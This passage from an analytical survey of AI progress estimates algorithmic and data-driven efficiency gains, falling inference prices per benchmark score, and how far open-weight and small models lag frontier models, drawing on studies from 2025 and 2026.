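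The estimate of the total gain is unstable because the team extrapolates from training runs of at most about 10^18 operations to runs over 10,000 times larger. If the gap between the two exponents changed by up to 25% in either direction, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might also narrow that gap. The analysis stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining loss, so it leaves out gains from post-training.

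Newer evidence on mixture-of-experts models suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much efficiency gains depend on scale. They count these models as a constant 2-fold gain. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the advantage over dense models grows as a power of training compute. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, but the mixture-of-experts model used less than a seventh of the compute. Forethought also cites a study that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 operations.

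The saving doesn't include memory, because Tian and colleagues' model has 17.5 billion parameters in total, nearly three times as many as the dense model it matched.

### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which several writers think explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI gives several reasons. Developers pay heavily for text aimed at the tasks they care about, and Surge AI, which sells them training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Models also kept improving in the year before the review, even though training compute grew little, and data explains this better than scale does. Ho concludes that both data and scale dependence are important, but isn't sure they account for all of the measured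 gains, because some studies exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations per model. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. The text collections ranged from web pages linked on Reddit to heavily filtered scrapes of the whole web. On ten fairly easy tests, better data increased compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and better recipes increased it 3.7-fold.

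Together they gave only about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the separate estimates would give 44-fold. As in the ablations, separate estimates overstate the combined gain. Patel and Han also warn against taking the result as proof that work on recipes was unimportant. Much of that work keeps large training runs from breaking down, which makes no difference to models as small as theirs.

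#### nanochat

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress into five categories:

- Changes to the learning algorithm itself, such as new architectures. Apart from the Transformer, Byrnes credits these with less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Methods that let models handle long texts. Byrnes considers these very important but has no estimate of their size.
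- Optimisations for particular hardware and training set-ups. They cut costs, but have a ceiling, since no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.
- Better data, including text by paid experts and the outputs of stronger models.
- Changes that give models new abilities, such as reasoning at length or handling images, which a single efficiency figure can't capture.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI used 32 Google chips for a week in 2019, at $8 an hour each, for a total of about $43,000. Seven years later, nanochat took three hours on eight Nvidia chips and cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could break down as follows:

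| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimisations | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Byrnes offers the split as plausible but did not check it in detail. The factor for data also depends on the test, because nanochat trains on educational web pages, which are especially good preparation for questions about reasoning and knowledge.

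#### The speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, gives firmer evidence on algorithms alone. People compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss in the shortest time, using the same training text. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), finds that competitors have cut training time about 30-fold from a baseline modelled on GPT-2, nearly all of it by using fewer operations. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the reduction averages about 1.6-fold a year.

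The yearly figure is less precise than it looks, because contestants made the gains in about two years, partly by adopting methods that others had published earlier. Contestants also tune their methods to this one task, so some of the gains may not carry over to other tasks.

Gundlach estimates that better data adds perhaps another 10-fold, which brings the total gain to 300-fold and the yearly rate to about 2.2-fold. But Gundlach puts the gain from text quality alone at only 2- to 4-fold. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same small collection ten times or more, and would have saved a lot of compute by collecting more text of the same quality. Byrnes's factor of 8 for data is close to Gundlach's 10, so they disagree mostly about whether using more text counts as using better text.

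The speedrun's savings are also slightly larger in smaller models. This fits a suggestion by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They accept that past progress favoured large training runs, but think this may be because developers were scaling up and so looked for methods that work at scale. Researchers limited to little compute might find methods that suit small runs. The speedrun is at least one example of people finding such methods once they had a reason to look.

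### Filtering helps small models most

The effect of data filtering also depends on scale, but in the opposite direction. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times.

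Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters did better on four of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, and that advantage showed no sign of reversing even after 100 billion tokens. The team suspects that a large model can store junk separately from useful material, while in a small one the two compete for space.

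Long training alone doesn't remove a small model's need for clean text. A model with 80 million parameters eventually did better without filtering on the 670-million-token sample, but never did on a sample of 10 billion tokens. So developers who overtrain small models on vast amounts of text still have good reason to filter it.

In practice, everyone filters training text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all of Common Crawl unfiltered would become the better choice only at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times the largest pretraining runs they could find estimates for. But the best filter becomes looser well before that. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, keeping the top 3% of documents worked best for small training runs and the top 10% for larger ones. For 10^23 operations, the predicted best share is 10% for one collection of text and 30%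 for another. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already found the same pattern in models trained on images and captions. Strict filtering leaves so little data that a model with a large training budget has to see each example dozens of times.

So Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data probably overstates how much the same improvements helped the largest models, though it may be about right for small ones.

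### Frontier models and small models compared

The experiments so far involve tiny models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at real ones. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, adjusted for guessing, and c is its training compute. δ depends on when the model came out and represents progress that all developers share. ν depends on who made it and represents that developer's "secret sauce". ε covers whatever is specific to that model. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%.

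The fit gives β = 0.789, so ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. Shared progress added 0.692 between the first period and the last, which is equivalent to using 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, times as much compute. Compared with a typical small developer's techniques, Microsoft's had the same effect as using 60 times as much compute, and DeepSeek's only 2.3 times. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

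The team then explained why the best score rose from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and why the compute needed to score about 15% fell from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: 30.2% to 84.6% | Smallest model above 15%: 16.6% to 18.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 | +0.8 |
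| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Training compute for frontier models grew about 5,000-fold, which accounts for more than 100% of their improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier models' performance to compute. The compute used to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, and shared progress and the developer's own techniques made up for the reduction about equally. When the team included small developers, the compute used fell 8,000-fold.

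The compute figures for GPT-4.5 and other closed models are estimates by outsiders, but the main pattern holds without them. A score of 15% is an easy target, and the compute needed for harder targets may not have fallen as fast. The study also leaves out reasoning models. When the team added ten of them, compute explained somewhat less of the frontier progress but was still the biggest factor.

The "secret sauce" also includes access to strong teacher models. As with Qwen3-30B-A3B, part of the 50-fold saving may therefore be compute that the developer had already used on a larger model.

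### Why small models still improve quickly

Small models improve fast even though better algorithms have done little for small training runs, partly because small models are no longer trained with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues' low figures apply to runs of around 10^16 to 10^18 operations. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 7 × 10^23, over 50 times what Gundlach and colleagues consider typical of notable models in 2023. The benefit of a scale-dependent method depends on training compute, so an overtrained small model gets much of it. It probably gets less than a large model trained with the same compute, because the Gundlach curves assume the best balance between size and data.

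Small models also benefit indirectly from methods that work only at scale, because they can be distilled from large models that use those methods. Byrnes considers distillation the main reason that running a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper.

Reasoning is another gain that doesn't show up in pretraining loss. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it improved models as much as using about 10 times the pretraining compute would have. Small models may have more trouble learning to reason on their own, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Forethought also reports that the gains from reinforcement learning level off much lower in small models. Distillation avoids this problem, as the Qwen3 results showed.

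Gundlach estimates that algorithms and data together give a gain of about 2.2-fold a year at small scale, while the working figure for catch-up progress is 10-fold a year. The remaining factor of roughly four or five must come from distillation, synthetic data, post-training, tuning to tests and errors in the estimates. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

The split matters to a developer with a fixed training budget. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would catch up in two years if progress was 10-fold a year, but would need almost six if there were no stronger model to learn from and progress was only 2.2-fold a year.

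## The falling cost of running a given capability

Since 2023, the price of getting a given score on a science or mathematics test has fallen roughly 5- to 13-fold a year. Developers publish their prices, but many keep their models' sizes secret, so a falling price is often the only public sign that a newer model needs fewer resources. This sign is unreliable because prices also depend on how much text each model generates, what chips cost and the seller's profit margin.

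### Tokens, tasks and computation

Leaving aside the tokens in the user's question, two formulas connect the usual measures:

- price per task = price per token × tokens per task
- computation per task = 2 × active parameters × tokens per task

Suppose that a small reasoning model replaces a large model that answered directly:

| | Older, large model | Newer, small model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
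| Active parameters | 200 billion | 10 billion | 20 times fewer |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | 10 times lower |
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 15,000 | 15 times more |
| Price per answer | 1 cent | 1.5 cents | 50% higher |
| Operations per answer | 4 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 25% lower |

The price per token has fallen 10-fold and the computation per token 20-fold, but answers now use so many more tokens that each one costs the user more and takes nearly the same computation as before. Because the price per token fell less than the computation, the seller may be taking a larger profit or using its chips less efficiently.

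A model with a high price per token can also cost less per task than that price suggests. In September 2026, OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for its new GPT-6 Astra as for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the average task in the Intelligence Index cost $3.26 with Astra and $1.99 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore cost only 1.6 times as much per task, so it must have used about a third fewer tokens, assuming a similar mix of input and output.

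### Prices per token up to 2025

Epoch AI's March 2025 estimates of how fast prices fall are still the most often quoted. Its researchers set milestones on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond. For each milestone, they listed the models that reached it at a new lowest price per token and fitted a line to the logarithm of the price. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone, and 40-fold a year for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond.

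The 40-fold figure comes from a line fitted to the prices of six models. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Microsoft's Phi-4 cost $0.12 in December 2024. That is a 313-fold fall in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. The fitted line is steeper because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi-4's.

The 900-fold figure has even weaker support. It matches the line for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which includes only four models, all released within seven months. Epoch AI itself warned that the fastest price declines were all recent and might not last. Phi-4 is also the last and cheapest model on nine of the 21 lines. None of those nine uses human votes, and Phi-4's advantage over GPT-4 disappeared when it was measured that way.

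Measuring the cost of whole tasks doesn't help much if the record is short. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* measured the cost of solving a set of programming problems and fitted a trend line to the same data in three standard ways. Depending on the method, the cost halved every 2.4, 1.4 or 1.0 months, which is a fall of 31-fold, 365-fold or about 3,200-fold a year.

### The price of running a benchmark

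Reasoning models generate so many more tokens that the price per token became a poor guide to what users pay. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the cost of running each model through a whole benchmark. They took the number of tokens each model used from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The prices came from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website from April 2024 to November 2025.

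They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is the log-odds of the score. β₁ measures how price rises with score, and β₂ measures how the price of a fixed score changes over time, so that price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main results exclude any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price.

The price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, it fell 4.7-fold a year. But that estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may have risen.

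The cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period, because those models were bigger and reasoned for longer. Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from higher spending. Among the models in the main GPQA Diamond analysis, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when the cost of running the test was held constant. In mathematics, holding the cost constant reduced the annual rise only from 2.6 to 2.2.

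### Subtracting competition and hardware

Prices can fall even when models don't improve, because sellers accept less profit or chips get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. The table shows the yearly fall in price after each step, with 90% intervals.

| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) |
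| After dividing by 1.43 for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |

The remaining fall of about 3-fold a year is their estimate of algorithmic progress, which they define broadly to include better data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation.

Limiting the analysis to open-weight models is meant to remove the effect of shrinking profits. Anyone with the right chips can sell access to an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The method assumes that open and closed models improve technically at the same rate, which the results give some reason to doubt. A closed model has the same price per token for science questions and mathematics problems, so shrinking profits should have lowered the cost of both by about the same factor. Yet excluding closed models removes a factor of 2.5 a year in mathematics and only 1.2 in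 science. The intervals are wide enough that this difference could be chance, but closed models may have improved faster at mathematics, in which case excluding them removes technical progress along with profit.

Gundlach and colleagues make a small error in the hardware step. They assume the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1/0.7, or 1.43. But the title of the Epoch AI page they cite gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which means dividing by 1.3. With that correction, the remaining fall is 3.5-fold for science and 3.6-fold for mathematics.

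A larger problem is that a chip's arithmetic per dollar is a poor measure of the cost of running a model on it. Producing text also depends on how fast the chip reads its memory, how well chips communicate and how many users' requests the software can process together. In a November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If hardware's capacity to run models outgrew its raw computing capacity by a similar factor of 1.8 in 2024 and 2025, better models would account for only about a 2-fold fall in price a year.

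The estimates also cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, with an interval that includes no fall. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the excluded models had different goals, such as speed. Even if they are right, users get the faster price decline only by switching to the cheapest suitable model whenever a new one comes out.

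Even for the models that offer the most capability for their price, the cost of running a given capability falls only 3-fold a year. This is much slower than the working estimate of a 10-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for training, probably in part because reasoning shifts some computation from training to use.

### Prices in 2026

The newest broad estimate shows a faster decline. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks for Epoch AI. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on puzzles based on games. Like Gundlach and colleagues, they counted the cost of answering whole questions, but they covered a longer period and different tests, which may explain their higher figure.

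Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest when a capability is new. The price of a given score drops by 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year), but by only 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). If the slowdown is steady, a new capability becomes about 37 times cheaper in its first year and a further 9 times cheaper in its second. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

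Their most striking example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, which fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. They call the earlier model o3, but Epoch AI elsewhere dates o3 to April 2025, so they may mean the smaller o3-mini.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline, using a price index built from 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models and their benchmark scores. Between 2025 and 2026, the price of an unchanged model fell by about 10% a year, and the price of a given level of quality roughly halved. Zhu's index tracks the whole market, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model at each score, which probably explains much of the gap between 2-fold and 13-fold. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning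 models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell.

Zhu's result is sensitive to which benchmarks are included. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly affected the ranking of models, but it changed the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the 0.73 Zhu had measured. Leaked questions may distort the other price trends just as much.

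A single new model can greatly reduce the cost of a given capability. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-6 Astra from two and a half months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If that pace lasted a year, the cost would fall about 9,000-fold, so it makes little sense to treat the pair as a trend. GPT-6.2 Sol also doesn't match GPT-6 Astra at everything. On a separate index of programming agents, it scored 3 points below its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, which had itself been 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra. On one of the tests in that index, it was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts.

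### What a price reveals about a model's size

OpenAI's price list alone could explain the 15%. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra per token of ordinary input or output, and a tenth as much per token of cached input, which is text the system has already processed. Agents use a lot of cached input because they reread their earlier work at every step. A mixture of the two discounts could bring Sol's cost per task to 15% of Astra's even if both models used the same number of tokens.

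Why OpenAI can charge so much less is harder to say. The price of a task is the product of several things:

price per task = tokens × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

The markup is the selling price divided by the cost of running the model, so it is below 1 when the company sells at a loss. GPT-6.2 Sol may have a fifth as many active parameters as GPT-6 Astra, or it may be nearly as large and sell at a lower markup. Outsiders can count the tokens but can't separate the other three factors.

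For open-weight models, whose sizes are public, price follows size fairly closely. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters cost $0.10, $0.72 and $3.50 per million tokens. The largest is 51 times the size of the smallest and cost 35 times as much. The price per million tokens was about 1 cent per billion parameters, though using this rate to estimate the sizes of closed models from their prices may be unreliable.

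Price cuts make price an unreliable guide to a model's size. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI has cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch. A size estimate based on price would have fallen to a fifth of its earlier value, even though the model was the same. The cut also equals more than seven months of progress at Roodman and Bye's average rate. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a developer repricing a closed model in their data, which ended in November 2025, so prices were probably better evidence of technical change then than they are now.

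Subsidies may also exaggerate the fall in costs. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested that prices would have fallen much more slowly if they had included AI companies' losses. But losses affect the trend only if they grow relative to costs. Suppose companies covered all their costs in 2023 and now charge a tenth of what it costs to run their models. If the price of a given score falls 13-fold a year, it falls about 2,200-fold over three years. The growing subsidy would explain a factor of 10, and costs would still have fallen 220-fold, or about 6-fold a year. Changes in markup can therefore account for most of the price difference between two models sold a few months apart, but not for most of the fall since 2023.

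Even an accurate estimate of operations per token would not show how much memory a model needs. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It cost $0.48 per million tokens, less than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, although it needs nearly ten times as much memory.

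## How long capabilities take to reach smaller models and cheaper hardware

On most tests, the best open-weight models of 2026 are three to seven months behind the best closed ones, and models that fit on one gaming graphics card are five months to a year behind. The delay is probably longer in ordinary work, and it can be much longer for a developer who has to train a model from scratch with far less compute than the leading developer.

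### From efficiency to delay

A follower with R times less training compute than the leader has to wait until the compute needed for a capability has fallen R-fold. If it falls g-fold a year, the wait ends after t years, when g^t = R, so

t = ln R / ln g

If the follower's compute also grows b-fold a year, the two rates multiply, and the lag shrinks to

t = ln R / (ln g + ln b)

The table gives the lag in years for a follower who starts with a hundredth of the leader's compute, at a low, middle and high estimate of g.

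| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Follower's compute stays fixed | Grows 1.4-fold a year | Grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

According to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), a developer whose spending stays constant gets about 1.4 times as much compute each year because chips improve, while the compute used to train deep learning models grew about 5-fold a year from 2010 to 2022.

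If the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's, R is larger for each new capability and the lag lengthens. If the leader's compute grows 5-fold a year, the follower's grows 1.4-fold, and g = 10, the lag increases by ln(5/1.4) / ln(10 × 1.4) years, or nearly six months, each year.

The formula assumes that the leader used no more compute than the best methods of the day required. It also assumes that the follower learns of every new method immediately, that new methods save as much compute in small training runs as in large ones, and that training takes no time.

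Leaders often use more compute than they need, which makes real lags shorter than the formula predicts. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations. The first open-weight model above 150 was Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released 8.4 months later. The table gives no compute figure for K2.6, but its predecessor, K2.5, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh of GPT-5's. If K2.6 took the same, the formula predicts a lag of 12.7 months at g = 10, and matching the actual lag would require a g of about 32. Moonshot may also have learned from the outputs of GPT-5 or similar models. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so this is only a rough check.

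### Models that fit on one gaming card

Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate of a 6 to 12 month lag comes from comparing two trend lines. Epoch set a model size limit for each generation of graphics card, 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then fitted one straight line to the scores over time of the best models within the limit, and another to the scores of the best models of any size. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

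| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (human votes) | 12.4 months |

The longer lag on human votes fits Epoch AI's warning that developers tune small open models to specific benchmarks, because votes are harder to prepare for than a fixed test. But the lag was shrinking, since small models' scores from those votes rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the best models.

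The size limits are generous for reasoning models because they leave room for only 8,000 tokens of conversation. At 20,000 tokens, the working memory grows from 6.6 to about 15 GiB, which would lower the RTX 5090's limit from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Users can avoid this by compressing the weights further or keeping some of them in the computer's ordinary memory, though this reduces quality or speed. Small models also appeared to improve faster partly because a bigger card raised the limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters.

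Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for open models of any size, was 5 to 22 months. Newer results for small models still depend on the index:

- **Epoch Capabilities Index.** A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored 144.9 in February 2026. That is above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 12 months earlier, and below o3, released 10 months earlier. The same model took 14 months to match o1, partly because it overshot o1's score.
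- **Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.** The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Simon Willison pointed to in August 2026 scored 52. The first model to reach 51 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March. This suggests a lag of only five or six months, if small updates to the index over the summer made no difference.

### Open-weight models of any size

Far more people have measured how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models. Epoch AI put the lag at an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and at four months from January to May 2026.

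The four-month figure is a low estimate because the researchers used a lenient test for catching up. For each day, they took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The open model had to score higher in only 5% of the resampled datasets to count as having caught up. When the researchers required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. On the same date, the best closed model led the best open one by an average of 8 points. Epoch AI compares this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

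Several others have made estimates with different tests:

- yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, also averaged the lags on 18 separate Artificial Analysis benchmarks.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).
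- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and so did Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluator METR on how long a task models can complete.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models work out from photographs how far someone has got with assembling IKEA furniture.
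- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | June | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| 18 benchmarks, averaged | June | just under 5 months | Dborin |
| Overall capability | July | 6 months | CAISI |
| Short hacking tasks | July | 4 months | AISI |
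| Long simulated cyberattack | July | nearly 7 months | AISI |
| Length of task completed | September | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Furniture assembly | September | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, composite index | October | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Frontier scores | December | 3 months | Raschka |

Some of these figures give the lag on the day an open model came out, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. If open developers set a new record every two months, the average lag is about a month longer than the lag at release.

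Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so its 2026 results show a shorter lag. On the ECI, the lag rose slightly. Dborin found that the lag was shrinking on the headline index but had stayed flat across the 18 benchmarks. Extending the headline trend gave a lag of zero on December 3, 2026, but Dborin did not take this forecast seriously. On that day, Raschka reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

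According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but trends fitted to a few record-setting models are weak evidence for such a forecast.

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so Chinese models lag by about as much as open-weight models do. On the ECI, the open Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's best closed model from the same month.

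These models are far too big for home use. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to 4 bits each, the parameters would fill the memory of about 47 RTX 5090s. Companies can still benefit from lower running costs. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier closed model. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

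### Benchmark lag and real-world lag

A benchmark lag ends when a cheaper model gets the same score as an older one, and a real-world lag ends when people can use it in the older one's place. DeepSeek released R1 about six weeks after o1 and roughly matched it on popular tests. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. This is surely an exaggeration, but they think the open models of mid-2026, unlike R1, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. By that standard, the real-world lag was well over a year.

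The two lags can look very different for a single model, as Kimi K3 shows. When Moonshot announced the model, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

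The British and American government testers then gave K3 harder practical tasks. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven. On 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, while the leading models averaged 20 such exploits.

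In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimates that Kimi K3 is at least four months behind, and most likely six. The post also notes that models now improve more in a month than they used to. The capability gap can therefore widen even if the lag in months stays the same.

#### Tuning and difficulty

Tuning to benchmarks is one reason for the discrepancy. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 seem to fit this:

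| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | public | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's programming ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. PortBench's secrecy can't fully explain the result, because ExploitBench is public and also shows a large gap. Difficulty may matter too. Scores on GPQA Diamond are close to the maximum, so good and excellent models get about the same score, while PortBench and ExploitBench are harder and require many steps. CAISI's table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from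 tuning to benchmarks and how much from difficulty.

#### Long tasks and missing knowledge

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors, it completes a 50-step task 61% of the time. With 95% reliability per step, it completes the task only 8% of the time, even though the difference on a single step is just 4 points. This may explain why AISI found a longer lag on the simulated attack than on short tasks. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because AISI has few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or planning ability.

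Gaps in knowledge matter most for small models. Small models have hardly improved at recalling obscure facts, but few benchmarks test this, so the measured lag to consumer hardware does not reflect it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) suggests that any frontier capability will probably be widely available in less than a year. This is a fair summary for exam-style questions, but too confident for long projects or work that relies on unusual knowledge.

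#### Unreleased models

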